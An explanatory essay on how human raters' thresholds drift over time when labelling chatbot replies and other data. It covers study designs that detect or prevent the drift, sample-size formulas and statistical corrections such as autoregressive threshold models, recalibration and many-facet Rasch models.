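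The more old data a project keeps, the more past standards go into its training. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the developers collected new comparisons in each of six rounds and trained the reward model on all the data available at the time. For direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model, they used only the latest batches. Using only recent data reduces the mixture of old and new standards but doesn't show which standard is better. The developers also made the prompts more complex as the model improved. More complex prompts may keep failures from becoming too rare, but they make it harder to tell from the labels whether the prompts or the raters have changed.

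### Training on approvals or on pairs

A developer who mainly wants to rank replies to the same prompt has good reason to prefer pairwise comparisons, because changes in overall strictness cancel and randomizing the replies' positions removes most position bias. An approval depends on the rater's threshold at the time, so its usefulness depends on how the project schedules the ratings. If raters see all models and all kinds of reply in random order, approvals can also produce a sound ranking, with some extra noise. If approvals come from thumbs-up buttons in a public product, the developer can't shuffle old and new versions, and a change in users' standards will look like a change in the model. Neither comparisons nor approvals protect against a drift in taste.

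But pairs don't show whether either reply is acceptable. A filter that blocks unacceptable replies needs an absolute standard, so a drifting threshold harms it directly. Suppose a developer sets the filter to block every reply that fewer than half of the raters would approve. If the raters' threshold has risen by 0.5 since the project began, the filter will block replies that up to 62% of them would have approved at the start.

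Whether that is an error depends on what the filter is for. Chen, Zheng and Zhu note that users' needs may really have grown, in which case newer labels better describe what people want now. That argument is stronger for helpfulness than for harm. A user who has seen better chatbots has reason to expect more from a summary, but bomb-making instructions don't become safer because raters have seen fewer of them lately.

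Combining the two kinds of judgment can reintroduce the drift. Chen, Zheng and Zhu rated the models' strength by counting each "both are bad" vote as half a win for each side, like an ordinary tie. Suppose one model wins two-thirds of the votes that pick a winner, and raters' rising standards reduce the share of such votes from 70% to 56%. The model's score then falls from 62% to 59%, and its lead in a Bradley-Terry model would shrink by about a fifth, even though voters who pick a winner still choose it just as often.

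## Study designs that reveal or prevent drift

A project can often keep drift from distorting its comparisons by shuffling the items that raters label. Detecting a shift in a rater's threshold costs more, because it usually requires labels that add little to the training data.

| Design | Drift an analyst can detect | What it only averages out | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate random order for each rater | Changes with position in the session | Effects of neighbouring items | Raters can't work through one topic at a time |
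| Interleaved model versions | Drift that affects one version more than another | Drift that affects all versions equally | New labels for the old model's replies |
| Random left-right positions | Changes in slot bias | Slot bias itself | Almost nothing |
| Reversed order for a second rater | Changes with position, as distinct from changes in the items | Drift in a straight line | Two labels per item |
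| Hidden repeats | Changes in one rater's labels for the same items | Nothing | Extra labels, which memory can distort |
| Fixed reference items across weeks | Slow drift and jumps between batches | Nothing | Extra labels every few weeks |
| Random, staggered start dates | Changes with experience, as distinct from changes on a date | Effects of experience on weekly averages | A slower start |
| Planned breaks | The part of drift that rest reverses | Nothing | Working time |

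### Shuffling the work

When each rater sees the items in a separate random order, as in PluriHarms, a steady change in a rater's labels must come from the rater rather than from the items. Random ordering also turns the effects of neighbouring items into noise that doesn't favour any one model.

In the search-engine comparison by Sakai and colleagues, random order hardly slowed assessors down, but those who worked in ranked order found their first highly relevant document after about 2–3 minutes instead of 4–8. Seeing a good example early could help a rater who is still learning what a good answer looks like, but a short, varied practice set would do the same without requiring ranked order in the real work.

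A project that compares two model versions also has to decide who judges which replies. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, studied this choice using nearly 140,000 ratings of machine-translated text. They simulated many studies that ranked translation systems, then checked how often a second study of the same design agreed with every significant difference in the first. Rankings were more stable when the same rater judged all the systems' translations of a document. Otherwise, one system may by chance get more of the lenient raters.

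The simulations concern steady differences between raters, not drift. Giving both versions to the same rater removes her drift from the comparison only if she judges them at about the same time. A project can ensure this by dividing the work into blocks of 20 replies, with ten from each version in random order.

Interleaving also changes the mix of items. If 20% of the old model's replies and 5% of the new model's are harmful, then 12.5% of an even mixture is harmful. Raters may apply a different threshold to this mixture than to the new model's replies alone. The comparison between the models is still fair, but the new model's flag rate may differ from the rate it would get if rated by itself.

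Drift is a more serious problem when raters change their minds about only one version. *Learning effects in visual grading assessment of model-based reconstruction algorithms* reports that radiologists grading the quality of abdominal CT scans increasingly disliked one version of the images. Raters might similarly tire of a chatbot that opens every reply with a compliment. Interleaving can't cancel such a change. An analyst can look for it by comparing the gap between versions early and late in the session, but this takes about four times as many labels as detecting a shared drift of the same size.

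For pairwise comparisons, the software should also randomize which reply appears on the left. About 780 comparisons are then enough to detect that raters choose one side 55% of the time, and the analyst can repeat the check for each month or each hour of the session. Detecting a change in this bias takes more data than detecting the bias itself. Showing every pair twice, in both orders, would double the number of comparisons.

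A second rater can instead go through the batch in reverse order, which separates the effect of position from that of the items, as in the mammography trial by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues. Averaging the two raters' labels cancels drift that is linear, but not drift that is fast at first and then levels off. Suppose both raters' thresholds rise by 0.3 during the first tenth of the batch and stay there. The average threshold is then 0.3 higher for items in the middle, but only 0.15 higher for the first and last items. Giving each rater a separate random order avoids this problem and requires no extra labeling.

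### How many items it takes

Suppose a developer wants to know whether raters have become more lenient between two weeks. The relevant change is a rise in approval from 50% to 55% for replies of the same quality, and the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. If raters judge fresh replies each week, the number needed per week is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

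where p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates. This gives about 1,560 replies per week. Much of the noise comes from the replies themselves, since one week's sample may happen to be better than the other's.

Hidden repeats remove that noise, because each reply serves as its own comparison. Let D be the share of repeated items whose label changes and d the net rise in approval. The number of repeated items needed is

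n = (1.96√D + 0.84√(D − d²))² / d²

If 20% of labels change and approval rises by 5 points, 12.5% of the items go from "reject" to "approve" and 7.5% go the other way. The formula gives about 625 items, each judged twice.

| Share of labels that change | Repeated items needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 310 |
| 20% | 625 |
| 32% | 1,000 |
| 50% | 1,565 |

The 32% in the table is the rate of changed answers in the small retest of ChatGPT comparisons described earlier. If half the labels change, the first answer to a balanced question does not help predict the second, so repeating items has no advantage over using new ones.

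Repeats can cost more even when fewer are needed, because the 625 second judgments are all extra work, while the 1,560 fresh replies can be part of ordinary work if the developer randomly assigns replies to the two weeks. Riley and colleagues advise projects with a fixed budget to collect one rating per item so that they can cover more items. Repeats are most useful when the developer can't randomize replies over time, for example because the new model didn't exist in the first week. Statistical models can also estimate drift from ordinary labels, but they require stronger assumptions.

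These numbers of repeats are enough to detect an average shift across the whole group. If 25 raters share the 625 repeats, each judges only 25, and a lenient shift in one rater can cancel a strict shift in another. Detecting a 5-point shift in a single rater would require that rater to judge all 625 repeats, which takes more than ten hours at a minute each. Detecting a 10-point shift would require about 155.

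Labels from the same person or batch also tend to be similar, so a project needs more of them than the formulas give. The initial calculation for the mammography trial gave 501,361 women in each group, and the total was then raised by 9% because cases in a batch are slightly alike. The adjustment can be much larger. If different raters work in the two weeks, each rater gives 40 labels and the correlation within a rater is 0.05, the project needs about 4,600 fresh replies instead of 1,560. Using the same raters in both weeks cancels out the constant differences between them, but they may still drift by different amounts.

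### What raters remember

A rater who recognizes a reply may just repeat her earlier answer. Survey respondents can often reproduce their own answers after 20 minutes, partly from memory, and they do so more often when the answers were extreme.

If a rater remembers a third of the repeated items and gives them the same label, a true rise of 5 points looks like a rise of 3.3, and the number of repeats needed increases from 625 to about 940. Remembering items doesn't create a false trend toward leniency or strictness, so a shift found with hidden repeats is still convincing, but finding no shift is weaker evidence that the rater's threshold stayed the same.

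Radiology researchers have more experience with this problem. *Memory bias in observer-performance literature* recommends showing images in a different random order each time and varying which condition comes first. It describes a gap of seven weeks between viewings as adequate, if a gap is possible. *Bringing light to the reading room* describes a more cautious study, in which four neuroradiologists looked for bleeding on scans in a bright room, then read the same scans in a dim room more than six months later.

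A long gap also gives raters' thresholds time to change. The neuroradiologists had a gap of half a year, and they all read in the bright room first, so any drift in that time would look like an effect of the lighting. Researchers who want to measure drift within a session can't wait seven weeks between repeats, so they have to rely on disguising the repeats among many other items.

Reworded prompts, like those Ghafouri and colleagues examined, are harder for raters to recognize than exact repeats. The two wordings may deserve different answers, so the analyst should randomize which one comes first.

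Rereading a reply can also change how a rater judges it. A joke may seem less funny the second time, and a dense explanation clearer. To detect this, a project can hold back some items from the same pool and show them for the first time alongside the repeats. If raters judge the repeats differently from these new items, repetition is probably the reason.

### Eighty repeats and a jump they missed

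The annotator check in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* shows that the placement of repeated items matters a lot. Two annotators judged 1,000 uses of "rather than" in research papers. In each of the two batches, the researchers took 40 items from early in an annotator's order and showed them again later.

One annotator repeated their earlier label on 61 of the 80 items, and the other on 67. To test for drift, the researchers compared how many labels changed to "annoying" with how many changed from it. Without drift, each such change is equally likely to go either way. The first annotator's changes were almost evenly split (p = 1), and the second annotator made only two such changes, both to "annoying" (p = 0.5).

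The p-value can't fall below 0.05 with fewer than six changes, even if they all go in the same direction. Most of the second annotator's other changes were between "legitimate" and "unsure", which don't count in a test of "annoying".

The repeats also could not detect the largest shift, the second annotator's jump from labeling 5.6% of recent uses "annoying" in the first batch to 10.0% in the second. No item appeared in both batches, so the repeats could only reveal drift within a batch. If about 8% of labels changed into or out of "annoying" between the batches, the researchers would have needed roughly 320 repeats across batches for an 80% chance of detecting this jump.

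The fresh items provide some evidence of the jump. The two rates correspond to about 14 of 250 items and 40 of 400. Chance would produce a difference this large about one time in twenty. The second batch also contained a larger share of recent uses, which were more often annoying. If annoying uses had become common enough to make her stricter with the label, her rate should have fallen.

The first annotator reported becoming more annoyed by the phrase, but called 11.5% of the recent uses annoying in the first batch and 11.6% in the second. Asking raters whether their standards have changed is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the change. Random order protected the paper's main comparison. The second annotator called none of the uses from 2019 annoying in either batch, so the jump in her ratings between batches doesn't explain why recent uses annoyed her more than older ones.

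### Changes over weeks and months

Having raters repeatedly label a fixed set of reference items can reveal jumps in their thresholds between batches. Unlike gold items, reference items need no correct answer, because the analyst compares each rater's labels with that rater's earlier ones. The set should contain many borderline replies, since a modest shift won't change the label of a bomb recipe or a harmless greeting. To make raters less likely to remember their earlier labels, a project could divide 300 reference items into three sets and show one set each week in rotation.

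Reference items also help when raters join or leave. If approval rises after new raters join, researchers can use these items to check whether the existing raters became more lenient or the new ones were lenient from the start. Reference items don't show why a rater changed, though, because a new rubric, fatigue or a different mix of items could each produce the same shift.

Staggered start dates help separate some causes of drift, such as practice and rubric changes. If all raters start on the same day, they have all been on the project equally long on any given date, so the effects of practice and a rubric change in week 5 can look alike. With staggered starts, practice effects appear at the same stage of each rater's work, while a rubric change affects everyone on the same date.

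The start dates have to be random. The 46 centres in the mammography trial each started when they obtained local approval, and centres that finish their paperwork quickly may also differ in other ways. The Chatbot Arena records have a similar problem. Voters who arrived later were harsher from their first vote, but because people chose when to arrive, the records can't show whether the same person would have been more lenient a year earlier.

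A project should also log anything that could cause a shared shift. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk recommend looking for sudden changes in the labels around rubric updates, new model versions and changes in a vendor's policies. They also suggest estimating each rater's recent exposure from the share of distressing prompts among her latest items. The effect of any strain carried over from earlier assignments should appear with a delay, whereas strain from the current task should build up within the session.

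A rater who has just seen many distressing prompts is probably also judging different replies than her colleagues are, so a difference in her labels could come from the exposure or from the replies. To separate the two, a study could randomly vary how many distressing prompts raters see before they label the same set of neutral reference items. If exposure shifts the labels on those items, the difference can't come from the replies.

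Planned breaks can partly reset a rater's threshold, as the English mammography records suggest, but the reset may also make ratings uneven. If raters flag more replies after each break, they judge replies at the start of a session by a stricter safety standard than replies at the end. Scheduling breaks at different times for different raters spreads this effect over all the replies.

To measure the effect of breaks, a project can randomly assign raters to shorter or longer sessions. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a similar comparison in airport security, where one group screened bags for 20 minutes and another for up to an hour with optional breaks. Both groups detected about the same share of simulated threats. A rating project should record false alarms as well as detections.

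### Changing the feedback

All these designs let raters set their own thresholds. A project can also try to move the thresholds by choosing which gold items raters get feedback on. Epping and colleagues tested this in a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images in contests for small prizes.

The 290 participants judged whether images of white blood cells showed blast cells. Two-thirds of the images were ordinary items without feedback, and 20% of these showed blast cells. The other third were gold items, after which participants saw the correct answer. The platform's users were randomly divided into four groups. In two groups, 20% of the gold items showed blast cells, and in the other two, 50% did. Within each pair, one group answered yes or no and the other used a slider to state the probability of a blast cell.

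When 20% of the gold items were blast cells, individuals missed 35–40% of the blast cells among the ordinary items and raised false alarms on 10–15% of the other ordinary images. When half of the gold items were blast cells, misses fell and false alarms rose, which brought the two error rates much closer together. Balancing the gold items raised the share of blast cells among all the images participants saw only from 20% to 30%, but raised it from 20% to 50% among the images with feedback. The shift in errors therefore fits the laboratory finding that people adjust to the errors they are told about.

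Feedback may explain only part of the effect, because the gold items also determined who won prizes. In the groups with few positive gold items, a participant could improve her score by becoming stricter. The experiment shows that the composition of the gold items matters, but it does not separate the effect of learning from that of the incentive. Participants also chose which contests to enter, and the experiment tested only two compositions.

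Epping and colleagues next combined the answers of nine randomly drawn people for each image. They also tried to correct the stated probabilities with a method called linear-in-log-odds recalibration:

ln[f / (1 − f)] = α × ln[p / (1 − p)] + β

Here p is the stated probability and f the corrected one. α and β are the values that best match stated probabilities to correct answers on the gold items. A positive β raises all the probabilities, and an α above 1 moves them further from 50%. Epping and colleagues fitted the formula first to each person's answers, and then again to the averages of nine people. The table gives the results for the groups with 20% positive gold items, counting a probability above 50% as "blast".

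| Labels | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One person, yes-no or stated probability | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| One person, recalibrated | About 58% | About 3% |
| Nine people, yes-no | 28% | Under 3% |
| Nine people, each recalibrated | About 55% | Under 3% |
| Nine people, each recalibrated, then the average recalibrated | About 9% | About 3% |

In 1,000 images with 200 blast cells, nine people answering yes or no would miss 56 blast cells. After both recalibrations, they would miss 18 and raise 24 false alarms. Averaging the stated probabilities without recalibration also reduced misses well below the yes-no level, because an estimate of 45% raises the average more than one of 5%.

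The researchers then trained image classifiers on each set of labels and tested them on new images with known answers. The classifier trained on yes-no labels from the groups whose gold items were 20% positive missed 24% of the blast cells, slightly fewer than the labels did. With the same gold items, the classifier trained on fully recalibrated labels missed the fewest. Balanced gold items also reduced the classifiers' misses but slightly increased their false alarms. The classifiers' probabilities were less accurate than those in their training labels, so the model's own calibration still needs to be checked even when the labels are better.

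### Why recalibration raised misses for individuals but not for crowds

Epping and colleagues suggest that recalibrating individuals can overcorrect and is unstable when each person has seen few gold items. A participant who judged the minimum of 200 images saw about 67 gold items, of which only about 13 showed blast cells.

However, even perfect recalibration should have increased misses here, because when blast cells are rare, weak evidence isn't enough to raise a well-calibrated probability above 50%. The individual error rates in the table correspond to a d′ of about 1.5 and a c of about 0.4. When 20% of the images are positive, a c of about 0.94 produces the fewest errors. At that threshold, a person misses 58% of the blast cells and raises 5% false alarms, close to what the researchers found.

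Averaging can also understate the raters' combined evidence. Suppose three people each give a well-calibrated 35% probability that an image shows a blast cell, when the base rate is 20%. Each has seen some evidence for a blast cell. If their evidence were independent, the combined probability would be 71%, but their average is still 35%. In one of the experiment's datasets, about 75% of the images with an average between 29% and 43% showed blast cells.

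Recalibrating the average corrects this underestimate. With illustrative values of 2 for both α and β, an average of 35% becomes 68%, while an average of 10% becomes 8%. Many blast cells then pass the 50% mark, but few healthy cells do. Recalibration in effect sets the crowd's threshold after the labels are collected. The formula keeps the images in the same order, so a developer who needs only yes-or-no labels could get the same result by lowering the cut-off for the average from 50% to 27%.

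The gold items used for this correction should have the same base rate as the ordinary items. If half of the gold items are positive but only 20% of the ordinary items are, the fitted formula will give probabilities that are too high for the ordinary items. A developer who knows the true rate can compensate, in this case by subtracting ln 4, about 1.4, from the corrected log-odds. In many projects the true rate is unknown, and labels from raters with drifting thresholds are a poor way to estimate it.

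Epping and colleagues advise keeping two sets of items. One has the natural base rate and is used only to monitor performance, while the other is used to give raters feedback and can have any mix the project chooses. Keeping the sets separate prevents the monitoring from shifting the raters' thresholds.

### Who decides where the threshold belongs

The main objection to balanced gold items is that they don't prevent a threshold from moving but push it to a place the project has chosen. Whether that place is right depends on the costs of the two errors. With these costs included, the formula for the best threshold becomes

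c = ln[(1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a miss)] / d′

where p is the base rate. If 20% of replies are harmful, a neutral threshold is best when a miss is four times as costly as a false alarm. If only 2% are harmful, a miss has to be 49 times as costly. A project that keeps its gold items balanced while its chatbot becomes safer is implicitly giving more and more weight to misses.

Balanced feedback can be sensible for harm labels. The project can agree on a rubric, have experts label borderline examples and state how many false alarms it will accept to catch one more dangerous reply. The feedback then gives raters a common standard and keeps them practised at recognizing rare cases. The evidence for it comes from people classifying blood cells with known diagnoses, so its effect on labels for long chatbot replies is uncertain.

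The method fits preference comparisons much less well. When raters choose between two replies in random positions, neither answer is rare, so there is no base rate to balance. Gold comparisons with an obvious winner can reveal inattention or slot bias, but they reveal little about close choices, which may have no correct answer to give as feedback. If the project rewards raters for agreeing with its experts about which joke is funnier, it will learn the experts' taste instead of the preferences it set out to measure.

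Random positions, interleaving and reference items without feedback are better suited to such tasks because none of them requires a correct answer. The developer still has to decide whether a new standard is better than the old one. Expert gold answers don't settle that question permanently, since experts' thresholds can drift too. If experts become more lenient and update the gold items, the feedback will make all the raters more lenient too, and agreement will remain high.

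## Statistical corrections and when they fail

A project can't shuffle the items after collecting the labels, but it can try to estimate how raters' thresholds moved and remove the effect. Whether this works depends largely on how it collected the labels.

### Why more labels may not help

Approvals depend only on q − θ, the difference between the quality of the replies and the raters' threshold, so they can't show which of the two has changed. This is an identification problem, and more labels of the same kind would not solve it. A Bayesian model will still divide the change between quality and threshold, but the division comes from its prior assumptions. Suppose approval rises from 50% in January to 65% in March, which means that q − θ has risen by 0.6. If the analyst assumes that changes in quality typically have a standard deviation of 0.4 and changes in threshold one of 0.2, the model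 will attribute 0.48 of the rise to better quality and 0.12 to a fall in the threshold. If the analyst swaps the two standard deviations, the model will attribute 0.12 to quality and 0.48 to the threshold.

Random order, hidden repeats, reference items and gold items can all help separate changes in the rater from changes in the replies, because they hold the quality of the replies fixed, at least on average, while time passes. Having several raters judge the same replies reveals only how the raters drift relative to one another. Suppose one rater approves 50% of the replies in the first week and her colleague approves 57% of the same replies. In the second week, both approve 57% of a new set. The first rater has become more lenient relative to the second, but she may not have changed at all. The new replies may be better by enough to raise her approval rate to 57%, and her colleague may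 have become stricter by the same amount. To detect a shift that all the raters share, some of the replies must also be repeated across weeks.

### Tracking a threshold from item to item

The simplest model of a wandering threshold is a first-order autoregressive process:

θ(t) = a·θ(t − 1) + noise

Here θ(t) is how far the rater's threshold is from its usual position when she judges item t, and a is the share of that deviation that carries over to the next item. Half of any deviation fades within about 3 items if a is 0.81, 17 items if a is 0.96, and almost 1,400 items if a is 0.9995.

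Vloeberghs and colleagues combine this process with a model of the answers:

P(yes) = σ(w₁ × evidence + w₂ × previous answer − θ(t))

The weight w₁ represents the person's sensitivity to the evidence, and w₂ represents any real influence of the last answer. The model is hierarchical, so it estimates separate values for each person but pulls them toward what is typical of the group when there is little data on that person.

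Gupta and Brody showed that a drifting threshold can look like a tendency to repeat earlier choices. Vloeberghs and colleagues confirmed this by simulating groups of 50 people who each made 5,000 choices with no real tendency to repeat (w₂ = 0). The false tendency grew as the thresholds fluctuated more.

The arithmetic is the same as for the court that groups its cases by country. If a rater says "harmful" 70% of the time during a long period with a low threshold and 30% of the time during an equally long period with a high threshold, she will say "harmful" 58% of the time after a "harmful" answer and 42% of the time after a "harmless" one.

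In another simulation, the simulated people did tend to repeat themselves, with a w₂ of 0.5. When the model tracked the threshold, its range of plausible values for w₂ included 0.5 in every condition, even when the threshold was steady. When the threshold fluctuated but the model treated it as fixed, the model overestimated w₂ and underestimated people's sensitivity.

Tracking works with moderate amounts of data. With 50 simulated people and 500 choices each, the correlation between the estimated and true thresholds averaged about 0.84, so the estimates captured about 70% of the movement. Individual correlations ranged from 0.59 to 0.96. The estimates of a and of the size of the noise were less reliable, with correlations of about 0.7 across people, compared with more than 0.9 at 5,000 choices each. Adding people improved estimates for the group as a whole more than adding choices per person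 did. These results are somewhat optimistic because the simulated data came from the same model that was then fitted to them.

Vloeberghs and colleagues also fitted the model to real perceptual decisions by 20 people who made 2,790 choices each. The estimates of *a* ranged from 0.81 to 0.96, so the fluctuations it found faded within a few dozen items at most, much faster than a drift over a working day. An autoregressive process has only one time scale, so an analyst who wants to detect both kinds of movement should add a separate term for slow change. Assuming a slow drift in advance is also risky. When the team simulated data from the 20 people's estimates and refitted the model with *a* fixed at 0.9995, it recovered the threshold less accurately for all 20.

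The fluctuations were sizable. With *a* = 0.9 and a noise variance of 0.2, both within the team's estimated ranges, the threshold has a standard deviation of about 1 on the logistic scale. By the attenuation formula, that would reduce a person's measured d′ by about 13%.

The model requires a measure of the evidence for each item. In a laboratory, the experimenter knows how strong each stimulus was, but nobody knows the true quality of a chatbot's reply. An analyst could substitute other raters' labels or a reward model's score. If that substitute misses something that varies over time, such as a run of unusually subtle jokes, the analyst will mistake its effect for a shift in the threshold.

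A random process is also a poor model of some shifts. De la Cuesta-Ferrer and colleagues changed how often each of two answers earned a reward, and their rats and pigeons moved their thresholds to the positions that earned the most. An autoregressive model could follow such a move, but it would represent it as a series of random changes and keep predicting a return to the old position. If a labelling project changes its feedback or its mix of items, the analyst should include those changes in the model as possible causes.

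### A shortcut that removes real habits

Lak, Hueske and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement biases subsequent perceptual decisions when confidence is low*, proposed a much simpler correction. They trained rats to smell a mixture of two odours and go left or right depending on which was stronger. After a rewarded choice, the rats were more likely to choose the same side on the next trial, especially if the rewarded choice had been difficult. The researchers wanted to know whether the rats were learning from the reward or only appeared to be because their preference for one side was slowly drifting.

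They reasoned that a reward can't influence a choice that came before it. A slow drift, by contrast, should affect the trials just before and just after the reward about equally. They therefore subtracted one from the other:

corrected influence = link with the next choice − link with the previous choice

The rats' tendency to repeat difficult rewarded choices remained after this correction. Lak and colleagues preferred the subtraction to modeling the drift because many different processes could produce slow fluctuations, and an analyst would have to guess which one was responsible.

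Gupta and Brody confirmed in simulations that the subtraction works when drift is the only link between neighbouring choices. When they gave their simulated animals real habits, the corrected results often showed different habits from the ones they had built in.

| True habit | Habit after the subtraction |
|---|---|
| Repeat after a correct choice, switch after an error | Approximately the true one |
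| Repeat after a correct choice, ignore errors | A false tendency to switch after errors |
| Repeat after every choice | A false tendency to switch after errors |
| Switch after every choice | A false tendency to repeat after errors |

The second row is the easiest to explain. Most choices are correct, so the choice before an error was probably correct, and the animal probably repeated it. The error therefore resembles the choice before it. The true influence of errors is zero, so subtracting this resemblance from it leaves a negative number, which looks like a tendency to switch.

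This failure could change a study's conclusions. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of neuroscientists, reported that its animals seemed to repeat their choices after both successes and errors, but that the corrected data showed them switching after errors. Gupta and Brody's simulations show that the correction would produce the same result even if the animals did tend to repeat their choices after both.

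For raters who get no feedback, the simplest version of the subtraction can't detect any habit. In a record of yes-or-no answers, changes from yes to no alternate with changes from no to yes, so their counts differ by at most one. The share of "yes" answers that follow a "yes" is therefore almost the same as the share that precede one, and the difference is about zero whether the rater tends to repeat answers, tends to switch or judges each item independently. The method can detect a habit only if the analyst also separates the answers by outcome or difficulty, as Lak and colleagues did.

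Gupta and Brody instead recommend estimating the drift and the habits together. On data from 19 rats with about 50,000 trials each, the subtraction made all the animals look alike, while their model preserved the differences between them. In simulations, the model recovered the true habits from as few as 1,000 trials. The model became unreliable when the random steps in the threshold were larger than the noise in perception. Even then it fitted the choices well, so a good fit doesn't show that a model has separated drift from habit correctly.

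This criticism applies to the correction and does not refute Lak's finding about rats. Lak and colleagues also had a point about models, because a model that assumes the wrong kind of drift can also show habits that don't exist.

### Strictness that changes from day to day

Testing organisations have long adjusted for strict and lenient examiners with the many-facet Rasch model. In its basic form, the score depends on the quality of the essay, the difficulty of the task and the strictness of the examiner. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, reviews versions in which strictness changes over time. For a single task, the odds that an examiner gives a score of k instead of k − 1 follow

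ln[P(k) / P(k − 1)] = 1.7 × [q − θᵢ(t) − dₖ]

Here q is the quality of the essay, θᵢ(t) is the strictness of examiner i in period t, and dₖ is how hard it is to move up from score k − 1 to score k. The factor 1.7 makes the logistic curve resemble the normal curve. A simpler version gives all examiners one shared shift per period, which can show that the group became stricter but not which examiners changed.

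Models of this kind need a convention to set the zero point of the scale. *Linking essay-writing tests using many-facet models and neural automated essay scoring* gives the usual one, in which the difficulties of the tasks add up to zero and the writers' abilities follow a normal distribution. This convention is harmless if each period's essays are a random sample. But if the essays get better over time, the improvement may appear in the model's estimates as increased leniency among the examiners.

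Earlier models estimated each examiner's strictness in each period separately. Uto links the periods by assuming that today's strictness equals yesterday's plus a random step. This is the autoregressive process with a = 1, but with one step per day instead of one per item. Each examiner's typical step size summarizes how much that person drifts.

In simulations where every examiner scored every essay, linking the periods reduced the typical error in the strictness estimates from 0.24 to 0.17 standard deviations of essay quality. When only two examiners scored each essay, linking reduced the error from 0.40 to 0.28. Much preference data has only one rater per reply, so the estimates would probably be even less accurate.

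Uto also tested the model on people whose drift was known. Ten raters scored 134 student essays over four days, a quarter of them each day and in a separate random order for each rater. Five others scored the same essays with instructions to behave oddly, and three of these had to change their strictness. The model estimated the following values, where higher numbers mean stricter scoring:

| Rater | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 |
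|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told to become stricter | −1.19 | −1.06 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Told to become more lenient | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.19 | −0.03 |
| Told to go up and down | −0.35 | 0.16 | −0.68 | 0.17 |
| Ordinary rater who drifted most | −0.58 | −0.94 | −0.56 | −0.36 |
| A steady ordinary rater | −0.71 | −0.71 | −0.68 | −0.72 |

The model detected all three planted patterns with only about 34 essays per rater per day. This test is more convincing than a simulation because real people produced the scores. The conditions were also favourable, since 15 people scored every essay and most of them were steady. Because the essays were in random order, the model could have detected even a shared drift. If everyone had scored the same quarter of the essays each day, it could not have distinguished a stricter group from a weaker set of essays.

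The result also depends on what the analyst assumes about step sizes. In simulations with two examiners per essay, assuming that nearly all examiners were steady smoothed out real changes, while allowing much larger steps made steady examiners look erratic. If the analyst has no better basis for choosing an assumption, Uto recommends comparing how well several fit the data.

### Workers whose accuracy changes

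Methods for combining crowdworkers' labels usually give more weight to workers who are more often right. Many assume that a worker's accuracy is constant. Tu, Yu and colleagues (2019) criticize this assumption in *Attention-Aware Answers of the Crowd* because attention rises and falls. Their model estimates attention along with the true labels and uses the attention estimates to suggest how many tasks to give each worker. *A Light-weight, Effective and Efficient Model for Label Aggregation in Crowdsourcing* (2022) presents a model that processes tasks one at a time, estimating the right label from the workers' current reliabilities and then updating those reliabilities before the next task.

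The evidence on whether accuracy changes enough to matter is mixed. In *A Dataset for the Validation of Truth Inference Algorithms* (2024), some workers' accuracy on a set of tasks differed from their overall accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. Chance can produce large gaps in small sets, but two workers with more than 50,000 labels each had good and bad periods that persisted from one set to the next, with a correlation above 0.3 between nearby sets. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016), by contrast, followed workers on three kinds of task for as long as they kept working and found that their accuracy changed very little. It measured accuracy partly by agreement with the majority, which would hide a drift that the workers shared.

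A single accuracy figure also can't show which way a threshold moved. When half the replies are harmful, a rater with a d′ of 1.5 labels 75% of them correctly whether her threshold is 0.5 too strict or 0.5 too lenient. But a reply she marks harmful has an 85% chance of being harmful if she is too strict, and only a 69% chance if she is too lenient. A method that tracks only accuracy would use 75% in both cases. Tracking her hits and false alarms separately would avoid this error, but it takes more data.

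Shared drift causes a worse problem. If four of five raters become more lenient, the fifth will start to disagree with the majority. A method that infers the right answer from the labels will then lower its estimate of her reliability and give her labels less weight, although she is the only one who has kept to the original standard.

Mou and colleagues use changes in accuracy for a different purpose, to decide whether a person or a model should handle each item. Their system bases this decision partly on whether the person's recent answers were right. In tests with simulated experts on images, chest X-rays and hate speech, it made better decisions than a system that ignored time. The approach depends on learning the right answers to some items soon after the person responds, which is seldom possible for matters of preference.

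### Adding a threshold to a reward model

A developer could build the same kind of term into a reward model. For approvals, the model would be

P(approve) = σ(r − θᵢ(t)), where θᵢ(t) = mᵢ + g(t) + zᵢ(t)

Here r is the reply's score, mᵢ is rater i's usual strictness, g(t) is a shift that all the raters share, and zᵢ(t) is the rater's own drift. For forced choices the threshold cancels, so the useful addition is a changing slot bias:

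P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + s·bᵢ(t))

The value of s is 1 if A is on the left and −1 if it is on the right. If raters also grade the strength of their preference, each grade k needs its own cut-off, which may move as well:

P(grade k or higher for A) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + s·bᵢ(t) − τₖᵢ(t))

The developer could account for drift in a rater's taste by adding a term such as uᵢ(t) × [length of A − length of B], where uᵢ(t) is rater i's preference for longer replies at time t. Each term covers only one feature, so the developer has to guess in advance which tastes might change.

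Training would adjust the scores and the rater terms together. For approvals, it would minimize

−Σ ln P(label) + Σ [zᵢ(t) − a·zᵢ(t − 1)]² / 2v

The first part rewards accurately predicting the labels. The second penalizes sudden jumps in a rater's threshold, and a smaller v makes the penalty stronger. After training, the developer would keep the scores and discard the rater terms. To build a filter that blocks bad replies, the developer would still have to choose a threshold.

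How much data this takes depends on whether raters drift together. Suppose 100 raters each give 40 approvals or rejections per session, and about half are approvals. Even if the reward model predicted quality perfectly, the standard error of one rater's threshold in one session would be about 0.32, the same size as a drift that raises approval from 50% to 57%. The standard error of a shift shared by all the raters would be only 0.03. Estimating individual drift therefore requires longer records or strong assumptions about how smoothly thresholds move.

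Even with these terms, a reward model's scores can still reflect the drift, as in the earlier example where all the short replies were rated in a lenient week. Telling the drift apart from a real preference for short replies would require labels for both long and short replies from the same period.

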